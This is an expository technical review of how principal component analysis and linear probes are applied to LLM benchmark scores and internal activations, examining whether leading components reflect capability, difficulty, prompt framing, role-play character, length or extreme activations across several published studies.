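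*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organization Epoch AI, applies PCA to benchmark scores with models as rows. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight benchmark scores. PC1 accounts for about half the variance. Its leading weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, down to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. A model with a high PC1 score therefore tends to do well across the benchmarks, and Epoch AI calls the component general capability.

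To judge how many components were real, Epoch AI used parallel analysis, which compares them with components from random data of the same shape. PC1 was far above the random level, PC2 was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. PC2 has positive weights on tasks in which a model operates software and negative weights on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, which is why PC2 is called "Claudiness". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a single capability number to each model, cites this result as a sign that one number can't describe a model fully. It also reports that PC1 corresponds roughly to that capability number.

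Other studies with this layout also find a dominant first component, though its share of the variance differs widely. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), PC1 explains 79.4% of the variance in frontier models' benchmark scores, and its eigenvalue is 9.53, compared with 1.79 for the 95th percentile of random data. *BenchScope* (2026) applies PCA within single benchmarks, and PC1 explains only 16.5% of the variance on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench. It still reflects general programming ability, while PC2 separates models specialized in code from general-purpose ones. Only these two components recur across different subsets of the models.

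The choice of models can also inflate PC1. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that correlations between benchmarks are higher when the models span many years, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Filling in missing scores may have a similar effect. In its PCA, Epoch AI filled the gaps with averages from the five most similar models, which probably makes the scores more uniform than they are. PCA also mixes measurement error into its components, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. A latent factor model instead estimates a separate error term for each benchmark.

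Epoch AI describes two possible causes of a clear ability component. Models may have one underlying ability that improves their performance on everything, or they may have many unrelated abilities that developers work on at the same time because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI regards the Claudiness component as weak evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

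## Difficulty that probes can read but the leading component may miss

RepCore's PC1 follows the pass rate to some extent, but only after training on correctness labels. Most research on whether ordinary activations contain information about difficulty uses linear probes instead of PCA. A linear probe is a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates, with weights fitted to predict a label such as difficulty. If a probe succeeds, difficulty is decodable, meaning that some direction in the activations predicts it. Difficulty is dominant only if it lies along the direction of greatest variance, which a successful probe doesn't show.

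### A direction with 1% of the variance

Suppose each question has a topic score $s$ with variance 60, a style score $q$ with variance 39 and a difficulty $t$ with variance 1, all uncorrelated, and that a model's activation is $(s, q, t)$. PC1 is then topic, with 60% of the variance and zero correlation with difficulty, and PC2 is style. A plot of these two components covers 99% of the variance but contains no information about difficulty, while a probe with weights $(0, 0, 1)$ predicts difficulty perfectly. Adding noise of variance 0.25 to the third coordinate would lower the probe's correlation with difficulty to $1/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 0.89$, still about as high as the best published results.

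Because the scores on different components are uncorrelated, the best possible linear probe has a squared correlation of

$$R^2=\sum_k r_k^2,$$

where $r_k$ is the correlation between difficulty and the scores on component $k$. The eigenvalues don't appear in this formula. A probe with a correlation of 0.88 has an $R^2$ of 0.77, and PC1 may contribute all of that or none of it.

In practice, probes are somewhat sensitive to variance. When a model has more coordinates than there are training questions, an unrestricted probe can generally reproduce any labels on those questions, even random ones, so only its accuracy on other questions is informative. Ridge regression limits this overfitting by penalizing large weights. Because a probe needs a large weight to read a low-variance direction, the penalty makes it rely somewhat more on high-variance components.

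### Human ratings and model results as labels

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models, mostly from the Qwen and Llama families. For each dataset, they sampled 500 problems and fitted a separate probe at every layer and every token position after the end of the problem. They used five-fold cross-validation to test how well each probe predicted difficulty. The difficulty labels for American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) problems and Codeforces programming problems came from human results, while those for GSM8K came from language models' results.

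| Problems | Source of difficulty labels | Best Spearman correlation | Reduction in the gap to 1 for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | Humans | 0.88 | 10% |
| Codeforces | Humans | 0.81 | 14% |
| GSM8K | Language models | 0.58 | 5% |

The last column follows from Lugoloobi and Russell's fitted power law, $1-\rho = C N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\alpha$ is 0.045, 0.066 and 0.020 respectively. The correlations are somewhat optimistic because each is the best over all layers and positions. But with 500 problems, chance variation is only about 0.01 near a correlation of 0.88 and 0.03 near 0.58, so picking the best can't explain the difference between AMC and GSM8K.

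Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode difficulty for humans better than difficulty for other models. But their comparison also changes the problems, and GSM8K's grade-school problems probably vary less in difficulty than the AMC problems. If the difficulties of the AMC problems had half their spread and the probe's errors stayed the same size, the correlation would fall from 0.88 to 0.68. Probing one set of problems with both kinds of label would show whether the conclusion holds.

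The gap has a weak trend with model size, which explains 40% of the variation in the logarithmic gap for AMC. Even Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, which presumably solves few competition problems, reaches 0.84. This suggests that much of what the probes detect is in the problem's text, such as its topic or notation, which a model can represent without being able to solve the problem.

To test whether the direction affects behavior, Lugoloobi and Russell added multiples of it to the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B while the model worked on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Steering toward "easy" raised accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, shortened the answers and led the model to write more Python code. Steering toward "hard" mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems. In the example they print, the unsteered model repeats one word until it reaches the length limit, so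 part of the improvement may come from breaking such loops. They steered only this model.

Steering is weak evidence about whether a direction accounts for most of the variance in activations, because the researcher chooses how far to shift activations along it. A large shift can change the output even if activations naturally vary little in that direction.

### Difficulty that is missing from the plots

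Actual activations can behave like the 1% example. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear probes on the final layer's activation at the last token have Spearman correlations of 0.82 to 0.87 with human difficulty ratings of math problems in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But in low-dimensional plots of activations from the first two models, problems of different difficulty overlap heavily. Some of the hard problems cluster in the Qwen2.5 plot, but the levels have no clear order. Lee and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on image–text pairs, where easy and hard items did separate in such plots.

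These plots are weaker evidence about PC1 than a correlation would be. A moderate correlation, such as the 0.46 from RepCore, is easy to miss by eye when there are many difficulty levels. The plots also don't always show principal components, since many researchers use nonlinear projections. Still, it's hard to see how difficulty could account for most of the variance and be barely visible in the plots.

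To check what else their probes might be reading, Lee and colleagues also controlled for the problem's topic, the prompt's length and the entropy of the first output token, which measures the model's uncertainty about what to write. The correlation between the probe and the human ratings then fell from 0.846 to 0.100 for Qwen, from 0.866 to 0.427 for the DeepSeek model and from 0.820 to 0.291 for Llama. They emphasize that all three correlations remain positive, but Qwen's is close to zero.

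Most of the drop must come from controlling for topic and length rather than entropy. Entropy's correlation with difficulty in Qwen is 0.599, and controlling for a single variable with that correlation could not bring 0.846 below about 0.75. Controlling for topic may be too strict, because some topics are harder than others. When Lee and colleagues applied the same probes to MATH-500 without retraining, the correlation for Qwen was 0.467 overall and 0.492 on average within the seven subjects. The probe's predictions therefore don't depend only on the broad subject, although they are much less accurate on these new problems.

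The researchers tested the effect on behavior by strengthening or weakening particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that move information between tokens. In the DeepSeek and Llama models, changing the heads linked to difficulty to make problems seem easier lowered an independently trained probe's prediction more than changing random heads did. In Qwen, changing random heads lowered the prediction more, by 0.370 compared with 0.135 for the selected heads.

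### Difficulty across 21 languages

Translation is another way to test whether a probe depends on the wording. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 translate the AMC problems from English into 20 other languages. They trained probes in one language and tested them in another, using only test problems that had not appeared in training in any language.

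In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, probes tested in the language they were trained on had an average correlation of 0.822 and did best around layer 30. Probes tested in another language reached 0.783 and did best around layer 16. Using the late layer for transfer between languages lowered the correlation by 0.177, whereas using the earlier layer within one language lowered it by only 0.014. In Qwen3 8B, the same-language peak also comes after the transfer peak, but both are in the first half of the network, at about layers 14 and 9 of 36, so the same-language peak is late only relative to the other. Civelli and colleagues described transfer from the later layers as poor in a preprint and as weaker in the version published at the ACL conference. "Weaker" fits better, since a correlation of about 0.61 remains in Llama.

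The loss must come from the probe's direction fitting other languages less well in late layers, because a constant offset between languages would add the same number to every prediction and leave the ranking unchanged. So for PCA on pooled languages, centering each language separately would remove the offsets, but difficulty could still split across several components.

The transfer shows that the probes don't depend on the vocabulary of one language. But translation preserves a problem's topic and most of its formulas, so the probes could still be relying on those.

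### Controls in the planning study

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested more directly whether probes merely recognize the type of question. Their benchmark has 1,040 questions in eight tasks, such as listing the actions that are currently possible or finding a fact that can never become true. They fitted an item response model with two difficulties per question,

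$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_1-b_1)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_2-b_2)}},$$

so a model needs both abilities to succeed. Here $b_1$ is mainly about applying individual actions and $b_2$ about exploring which states are reachable. Ridge probes then predicted both difficulties from the activations of two Qwen3.5 models. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over the two difficulties.

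| Input to the probe | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3.29 | 2.72 |
| Task identity only | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Surface features only | 3.81 | 3.81 |
| Activations without surface features | 3.37 | 3.60 |
| Activations, shuffled difficulties | 3.99 | 4.24 |

Huang and colleagues held out one entire task for every test. This prevents a probe from recognizing the task and returning its average difficulty, which would otherwise work well because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. It also makes the task-identity baseline very weak, because the label of a task that never occurs in training contains no usable information. The baseline can only guess an average, so its error of 4.00 is best read as the error from guessing. Probes on the activations have an error 18% lower than this in the smaller model and 32% lower in the larger one.

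The surface features are the number of available actions, the number of predicates, the length of the plan and an estimate of how many options each state offers. Predicting difficulty from these alone, to test whether problem size is enough, is only slightly better than guessing. For a stricter test, Huang and colleagues removed everything in the activations that the features predict linearly. The smaller model kept most of its advantage over guessing, but the larger one lost about two thirds of it. They interpret the larger model's lower error as a sign that it encodes planning difficulty more explicitly. But with surface features removed, its error is higher than the smaller model's (3.60 against 3.37), so its advantage seems to come from encoding surface features better.

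Shuffling the difficulties among the questions tests whether the procedure finds patterns in noise. The resulting errors are not meaningfully better than guessing, as they should be. The real probes still have one advantage, because Huang and colleagues chose the layer with the lowest error on the held-out tasks themselves.

### How difficulty could become the leading component

If activations move a distance $\beta$ for each unit of difficulty, the variance along that direction is $\beta^2$ times the variance of difficulty among the questions. A researcher can therefore change PC1 by choosing different questions, without changing the model. In the example with topic and style, difficulty would become PC1 if its standard deviation were more than $\sqrt{60} \approx 7.7$ times as large, or if all the questions had the same topic and style.

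Difficulty can also be the leading component if it affects many coordinates slightly, as size did in the fossil teeth. Suppose a model has 4,000 coordinates with independent noise of variance 1, and difficulty, which also has variance 1, shifts every coordinate by 0.1 per unit. The shared direction then has variance $1 + 4000\times0.01 = 41$, while every other direction has variance 1. Difficulty is clearly PC1, even though PC1 has only 1% of the total variance. The same share was not enough in the earlier example, where topic and style had most of the rest.

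Huang and colleagues found difficulty spread this widely. In one layer of the 27B model, 4,960 of 5,120 neurons correlated significantly with at least one of the two difficulties. Probes that used only the 50 most selective neurons did worse than probes that used the whole layer. However, other properties of the questions may be spread just as widely, so these results don't establish which property the leading component reflects.

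### Sparser states for harder inputs

Difficulty could also change the form of an activation. According to Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, harder inputs give sparser activations in the final layer at the last input token. Their main measure is the share of an activation's squared size that lies in its largest coordinates:

$$\text{Top-}k\text{ energy}=\frac{\sum_{i\in \text{largest }k\%}h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2}.$$

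Jin and colleagues varied difficulty in four ways: harder math problems, more answer options, contexts that contradict what the model has learned, and longer contexts. Sparsity rose in each case. On MATH-500, its correlation with the five difficulty levels is above 0.89 in Qwen2.5-7B, almost certainly because it was calculated from the average sparsity at each level. They describe the effect as noisy for individual questions. On 10,000 problems from another dataset, they report p-values below $10^{-117}$, but with that many problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce such values.

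They attribute the effect to training rather than architecture. When they trained four small transformers on invented facts and rules, only the largest showed a consistent trend. After 2,500 training steps, the top 5% of its coordinates contained 29.6% of the energy for memorized facts and 30.1% for the hardest questions. The direction of the difference supports their explanation, but half a percentage point is unlikely to change PC1.

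Even a large difference in sparsity between easy and hard questions would not determine PC1. Suppose half the questions are easy and have the activation $(1,1,1,1)$, while the hard ones all have $(2,0,0,0)$. The largest coordinate contains a quarter of the energy for an easy question and all of it for a hard one. Activations differ only between the two groups, so in this example PC1 reflects difficulty and explains 100% of the variance.

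Suppose instead that the hard questions concentrate on different coordinates, with equal numbers at $(2,0,0,0)$, $(0,2,0,0)$, $(0,0,2,0)$ and $(0,0,0,2)$. Every question is exactly as sparse as before, but the first three components now explain 29% of the variance each and have zero correlation with difficulty. Difficulty is the last component, with 14%. On a plot of the leading components, easy questions sit at the center and hard ones scatter around them, so difficulty appears as distance from the center instead of position along an axis.

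PC1 depends on whether activations for hard questions concentrate on the same coordinates, which an average sparsity score doesn't measure. Rotating all the activations would also change their sparsity without changing any PCA score or share of variance.

### The number of components in one reasoning chain

Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, apply PCA separately to each solution, using the tokens that a model generates while reasoning about the problem as rows. They count the components needed to reach a chosen share of the variance, and find that harder problems need more. On 86 problems from MATH-500, this count separates easy problems from hard ones with an AUC of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.96 in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

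Hard problems seem to produce activations that are more concentrated by one measure and more spread out by another. The two findings are compatible because Jin and colleagues measure the coordinates of one vector before the answer begins, while Masoomi and colleagues measure how the vectors change during the answer. Answer length also affects the second measure, because the number of tokens limits the number of components and models usually write longer solutions to harder problems.

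The number of components also does not show what any of them represents. If a PCA over questions averages activations over tokens, it loses the variation within each chain. The number of components could therefore separate easy and hard problems perfectly even if PC1 of the averaged activations did not reflect difficulty at all.

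## Leading components set by the choice of prompts and roles

PCA can only find differences that exist in the rows, so researchers who write their own prompts often unintentionally influence which components can come first.

The effect is easy to calculate when the prompts fall into two groups. If a share $p$ of the rows belongs to one group, and the groups' mean activations lie a distance $D$ apart, the difference between the groups contributes a variance of

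$$p(1-p)D^2$$

along the line that joins the two means. With $D=4$, this is 4 if the groups are equally large but only 0.76 if one of them makes up 5% of the rows. An unrelated signal with variance 2 would be PC2 in the first case and PC1 in the second, although the model is the same.

### Six framings and a "prompt modified" component

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, studied whether models represent facts about their own situation, such as whether someone is testing them. They chose six properties and wrote a pair of short framings for each. For perceived risk, the framings describe the problem as either safety-critical or a practice problem with no stakes. Both framings precede the same questions, which come from GSM8K for four properties and from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam in many subjects, for the other two.

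For each property, the researchers subtracted the mean activation under the second framing from the mean under the first. They then ran PCA on the six difference vectors in each model. Difficulty is unlikely to be PC1 here, because both framings precede the same questions and most of what the questions contribute cancels in the subtraction.

They also trained a linear probe for each property to tell its two framings apart. The last two columns of the table describe these probes.

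| Model | PC1 share | PC2 share | Largest absolute cosine between two probes | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 91.6% | 7.6% | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.9% | 2.3% | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.0% | not given | 0.04 (three probes only) | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.1% | 2.8% | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 68.0% | 31.6% | 0.16 | 0.74 |

The six mean differences seem to lie almost along one line, but the six probes are nearly at right angles to one another (their average absolute cosine in Qwen3-235B is 0.05). Li and colleagues interpret PC1 as a shared signal that the prompt has been modified, and they think the probes capture what is specific to each property.

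The two results are compatible, because a probe takes account of how much activations vary within each group and a mean difference doesn't. If activations are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ under both framings, the best linear probe for a mean difference $d$ has weights proportional to

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}d.$$

The probe therefore gives little weight to directions in which activations vary a lot from question to question. Suppose the six mean differences are $d_k=10u+e_k$, where $u$ and the six $e_k$ are mutually orthogonal unit vectors. Any two mean differences have a cosine of 0.99. But if the variance within each group is 1,000 along $u$ and 0.04 in every other direction, the probe for property $k$ has a weight of 0.01 on $u$ and 25 on $e_k$. The six probes are almost exactly orthogonal, and each is right more than 99% of the time.

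In this example, PC1 accounts for 99% of the total in PCA without centering. Centering subtracts the average of the six vectors, which removes $10u$ from each and leaves five components with 20% each. A signal that all six contrasts share equally therefore cannot appear in a centered PCA.

Li and colleagues do not say whether they centered the vectors. They report a share for PC6 in four of the models, and it is 0.0% in each. This is consistent with centering, because six centered vectors span at most five dimensions. Common PCA software also centers by default. The zeros don't prove centering, though, because very small shares evidently round to 0.0%, as PC5's does in Llama-4.

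If the vectors were centered, PC1 must be a direction along which the contrasts differ. A single pair of framings may change the activations much more than the others do. Suppose the six mean differences are all at right angles, one with length 10 and the other five with length 1. They have no direction in common, but PC1 accounts for 95% of the total with or without centering, which is about its share in Qwen3-235B. Dropping the long vector would leave five of equal length and no leading component.

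The framings seem to differ in strength. One framing for computational effort is a request for an immediate answer with no explanation, and the other is a request for all the reasoning. Qwen3-235B's answers are about a quarter as long under the first as under the second, while the two framings for evaluation awareness hardly change answer length. The effort contrast may therefore also be much larger in the activations. The lengths of the six vectors and the cosines between them would show whether it is, but Li and colleagues report neither.

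The "prompt modified" reading also fits the design poorly. Both framings in a pair add text before the question, so any effect of merely adding text would be present in both means and cancel when one is subtracted from the other. All six vectors could then share an effect only if the first framings had something in common that the second ones lacked. The researchers also chose which framing comes first. Swapping the two framings for one property reverses that vector, which changes a centered PCA even though the model is the same. A more direct test would compare each framing with the bare question and with a neutral prefix of the same length.

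The probes' orthogonality is also weaker evidence than it seems. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so unrelated probes will be nearly orthogonal whatever they detect. In Llama-4, the probe for audience expertise performs below chance, with an accuracy of 0.43, yet its cosine with each of the other five probes is 0.00.

The accuracies also call for some caution, because every accuracy for an individual layer in Qwen3-235B and Llama-4 is a multiple of 1/7. This suggests test sets of about seven prompts instead of the 80 that the described split would give. Qwen3-235B's probes are perfect at so many layers that chance is an unlikely explanation. Llama-4's probe for perceived risk is perfect at only one of the ten listed layers and scores between 0.57 and 0.71 at the others, so its perfect score could well be due to chance.

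Six vectors provide little evidence about the leading component in general. They reflect the effects of twelve sentences that the researchers chose, and one pair with an unusually strong effect can determine the result. Six scores per model are also too few to distinguish moderate agreement between models from chance.

### Hundreds of roles and the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues' PCA of role-playing has hundreds of rows per model, so any single role is unlikely to determine PC1. They used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up 275 roles, from *gamer* to *oracle*, with five system prompts for each. The study's three models, Gemma, Qwen and Llama, then answered the same 240 questions in every role. Another model classified each response as playing the role fully, playing it partly while still identifying as an AI, or not playing it at all. The study averaged activations separately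 for full and partial responses, so one role could contribute two rows.

Roles such as *bard*, *ghost* and *leviathan* lie at one end of PC1, and roles such as *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant* lie at the other. Lu and colleagues also located each model's ordinary responses, given without a role, on every component. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, these responses lie 0.03 from one end of PC1 and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of the next nine components. The researchers therefore interpret PC1 as similarity to the model's default Assistant character.

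This component is very unlikely to reflect question difficulty, because every role answers the same questions and centering removes their average contribution, although the judge's filtering may leave a small imbalance. Architecture is also an unlikely explanation, since nothing in the design of a transformer would put ghosts and consultants at opposite ends of the component. The three models agree closely on PC1, with correlations above 0.92, presumably because they learned about these characters from similar text.

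The three models could have similar scores on PC1 even if it explains much less of the variance in one model than in another. Reaching 70% of the variance takes 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Since PC1 is the largest component, it must explain at least 17.5% of the variance in Gemma, 8.75% in Qwen and 3.7% in Llama.

The list of roles also affects which contrast becomes PC1. A list made up only of professions would have few rows at the fantastical end, so by the $p(1-p)D^2$ formula the contrast could stop being PC1. Separating full from partial role-play may strengthen the contrast, since a model that still identifies as an AI is by definition closer to its default character. Rerunning PCA on only the full role-play rows would show how much this separation matters.

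A second analysis gives some reassurance about the choice of roles. Lu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 240 character traits, subtracting responses that suppress a trait from responses that display it. PC1 runs from traits such as *calm* and *conscientious* to *flippant* and *bitter*, and its correlations between models are above 0.81. Later components also correlate more strongly between models than they did for roles, with all correlations for the first three components at least 0.70. But Claude Sonnet 4 helped write this list too, and developers deliberately encourage or discourage many of these traits in chat models.

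Lu and colleagues caution that PC1 may not be an Assistant Axis in every model. For most of their experiments, they define the axis directly as the mean activation of the default Assistant minus the mean of the full role-play vectors. Its cosine with PC1 is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. A cosine of 0.71 means about half of the axis's squared length lies along PC1, so the two directions are related but not interchangeable.

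### The same roles in a base model

Developers make chat models by further training base models, which are trained only to continue text. To find out whether the role components exist before this further training, Lu and colleagues repeated the PCA in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat version. It makes sense to compare the axes directly because the chat version started from the base model's weights.

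For this test, the base model processed responses that the chat version had written, so both sets of activations come from identical text. If the bard answers in verse and the consultant in bullet points, style alone will separate them in both models. The result shows that the two versions represent these texts in much the same way, which is a weaker finding than showing that the base model adopts the same characters unprompted.

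Individual role vectors have cosines above 0.99 between the two versions. If these vectors were not centered, the high cosines are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear, because a model's activations usually share a large common part. The cosines between the principal components are more informative because centering removes that part.

A steering experiment gives better evidence that the base models contain something like this axis. Lu and colleagues added the chat version's axis to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end produced more completions about supportive and professional work and fewer about religious purposes. The base models wrote these completions themselves, so the style of the chat model's responses can't explain the change.

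### Question type, length and difficulty

The studies of framings and roles both used the same questions under every condition. Comparing different sets of questions is riskier, because the sets usually differ in several ways at once. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared questions that require reasoning with questions that require recall. They took activations at the last token of the question in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and subtracted the mean for recall questions from the mean for reasoning questions. PC1 of the pooled activations captures most of this difference, as expected when two large groups lie far apart.

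The reasoning questions come from GSM8K, its multilingual version MGSM and half of MMLU-Pro. The recall questions come from PopQA (a set of short factual questions), the humanities part of the Chinese exam C-Eval and the other half of MMLU-Pro. Hong and colleagues point out that the same direction separates the two types across subjects, languages and formats. The two halves of MMLU-Pro share a format, so the difference between multiple-choice and open questions cannot explain why they separate.

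The direction could instead reflect arithmetic. GPT-4o divided MMLU-Pro by giving each question a reasoning score, with instructions to add 0.5 if the question contains numerical values and 0.3 for each calculation step. Questions scoring above 0.5 counted as reasoning, so numbers and a single calculation were normally enough. Positions along the direction have a Spearman correlation of 0.840 with these scores in Llama 3 8B and 0.752 in Mistral 7B, but a direction that responded to numbers and formulas would also correlate strongly with them.

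Difficulty is another candidate, and the models' accuracies allow a rough check.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, recall half | MMLU-Pro, reasoning half | PopQA (recall) | GSM8K (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1% | 24.2% | 33.4% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.5% | 29.2% | 29.2% | 61.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8% | 20.8% | 30.1% | 35.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4% | 11.3% | 19.2% | 11.5% |

Difficulty alone can't explain why the direction groups GSM8K with the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro. A component that followed difficulty would separate the two halves of MMLU-Pro, because the reasoning questions are harder for all four models. But GSM8K is easier than PopQA for every model except OLMo, so in the other three models such a component would put GSM8K on the same side as the recall half. The comparison is rough because PopQA and GSM8K use different answer formats and numbers of worked examples.

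The direction may still reflect question length, because PopQA questions are short, grade-school word problems are longer, and Hong and colleagues describe no comparison between questions of equal length. They do show that adding the direction to activations can improve answers. In Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro rose from 29.2% to 44.7%. This shows that the direction affects performance, but not whether it represents reasoning, arithmetic or something else that reasoning questions have in common.

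A related test is harder to interpret. The researchers selected 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3 8B had answered incorrectly and whose position along the direction disagreed with their label. Shifting the activations to the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 0.21. However, accuracy started at 0 only because the test used questions the model had missed, and random guessing among ten options would score about 0.10. Shifts of the same size in random directions would be a useful comparison.

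### How closely length and difficulty are related

Length is a confound only if longer questions tend to be harder or easier. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026) measured this in *Too long; didn't solve*, using 607 new mathematics problems written by experts. Five models attempted each problem five times. A problem's average failure rate had a Spearman correlation of 0.28 with its word count and 0.32 with the word count of its reference solution.

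Problem length thus accounts for about 8% of the variation in the problems' difficulty ranks. In a regression that allows for differences between the models, doubling a problem's length is associated with a failure rate about 8 percentage points higher. Cabrera and colleagues find that this effect varies little between models, but the estimated standard deviation of the slopes is about two thirds of the average slope, so the models may well differ in how much length matters. With only five models, that estimate is very uncertain.

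They call the relationship descriptive and warn that length may be a confounder. Long problems could be harder because there is more to read, or because complicated mathematics takes longer to state. The correlation could also be stronger in an ordinary benchmark, because this problem set has a narrower range of difficulty. The experts wrote the problems to make current models fail, and rejected or revised those that two strong models could solve.

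The model is given the problem but not the reference solution, so of their two lengths, only the problem's can affect an activation taken before the answer begins. An activation averaged over the answer may also reflect how much the model wrote. Since models often write more for harder problems, a component could track answer length and be mistaken for one that tracks difficulty.

Prompt format can also determine PC1. An activation at the last token depends heavily on what that token is. If easy questions end in a question mark and hard ones in a list of options, PC1 may reflect only the different endings. Subtracting the activations of paired words doesn't always remove such effects. If one word is a single token and its partner splits into three, the difference reflects token count as well as any difference in meaning.

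### Varying length and difficulty independently

Suppose difficulty $t$ and length $\ell$ both have variance 1, and a model's activation is $(t, 2\ell)$. If the two are uncorrelated, PC1 is length with 80% of the variance, and PC2 is difficulty with 20%. Now let $t$ and $\ell$ have a correlation of 0.6. The covariance matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1.2\\ 1.2 & 4\end{pmatrix},$$

and PC1 accounts for 88% of the variance. Its correlation is 0.99 with length and 0.70 with difficulty. A researcher who measured only difficulty would probably conclude that PC1 represents it. If the correlation between length and difficulty were 0.28, as in the mathematics problems, PC1 would still have a correlation of 0.36 with difficulty.

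Controlling for length after the PCA helps, but by then the correlation between length and difficulty has already affected the direction of PC1. In the example, PC1 is tilted about 19 degrees from the length axis towards difficulty. A crossed design avoids this by using questions in which length and difficulty are uncorrelated.

The simplest version has four groups of equal size, with short easy questions, short hard ones, long easy ones and long hard ones. All four should cover the same topics, use the same format and end in the same words. A researcher can make a problem harder or easier without rewording it by changing the numbers. For example, $27\times38$ is harder than $20\times30$, though both have the same number of digits. The benchmark GSM-Symbolic, which Hong and colleagues use in some of their experiments, contains 50 versions of each of 100 grade-school problems, made by changing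 details such as the numbers. To vary length, the researcher can add background that doesn't affect the answer, or state a long problem more briefly.

Added background may distract a model and make the problem harder. The researcher should therefore measure pass rates on the finished questions, preferably with models other than the ones being studied, and revise the questions until length and pass rate are uncorrelated. Models also split text into tokens differently, so questions of equal length for one model may differ in length for another. It's safest to check the balance using each model's own token counts.

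The researcher then runs PCA on each model separately and compares the average PC1 scores of the four groups. If PC1 follows length, the long questions score higher than the short ones at both levels of difficulty (or lower, since the sign is arbitrary). If it follows difficulty, the hard questions score differently from the easy ones at both lengths. PC1 may also separate hard from easy only among the long questions, which a single correlation with difficulty would not reveal. Because the groups are balanced, the shares of score variance due to length, difficulty and their interaction do not overlap, and they add up to at most 100%.

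The order of the components still depends on the questions. If the long questions are 50 times as long as the short ones, length could be PC1 because its range is so wide, but it might not come first in an ordinary benchmark, where lengths may vary much less. It is more useful to measure how far activations move for each doubling of length and for each unit of difficulty. These distances, together with the spread of length and difficulty in a particular benchmark, determine how much variance length and difficulty would each contribute there.

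## Leading components set by a few extreme activations

Even when the questions are balanced for length and format, a few rows of activations that are much larger than the rest can determine the leading component, because variance depends on squared distances from the mean. Many transformers produce such extreme activations, and so do some image networks with older designs.

### How 1% of the rows can determine PC1

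Suppose a table has 100,000 rows, one per token, and 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, so each direction has 0.1% of the variance. Adding 1,000 to the first coordinate in 1% of the rows increases its variance by $0.01\times0.99\times1{,}000^2 = 9{,}900$, by the $p(1-p)D^2$ formula for two groups. The original variance totals only 1,000 across all coordinates, so the first coordinate becomes PC1, with 91% of the variance. Its scores mainly distinguish the extreme tokens from the rest.

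Even if the ordinary variation on the same coordinate followed difficulty exactly, PC1's correlation with difficulty over all rows would be only $1/\sqrt{9{,}901}\approx0.01$, so difficulty would be hard to find. Deleting the 1,000 extreme rows would return PC1's share of the variance to about 0.1%.

Two models can agree on such a component just because their extreme activations occur at the same tokens. The correlation between their PC1 scores then measures only how much the two small sets of tokens overlap. If the same 1% of tokens are extreme in both models, the correlation is almost 1, whatever the models do with the other 99%. If the second model also has equally extreme activations at another 1% of tokens, the correlation drops to 0.70.

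### Attention sinks and massive activations

In transformers, extreme activations are closely linked to the attention mechanism. When an attention head processes a token, it computes a weighted average of vectors from that token and the earlier ones. It gives each of these tokens a score $s_j$ and turns the scores into weights:

$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}.$$

A head's attention weights are positive and sum to 1, so the head must always attend to something. According to a common explanation, a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to put its weight somewhere harmless. The first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it.

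An attention sink is an early or special token that receives much of the attention even though it matters little for the current prediction. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) count a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half of the heads give the first token an average weight above 0.3. They average only over attention from tokens at position 16 or later.

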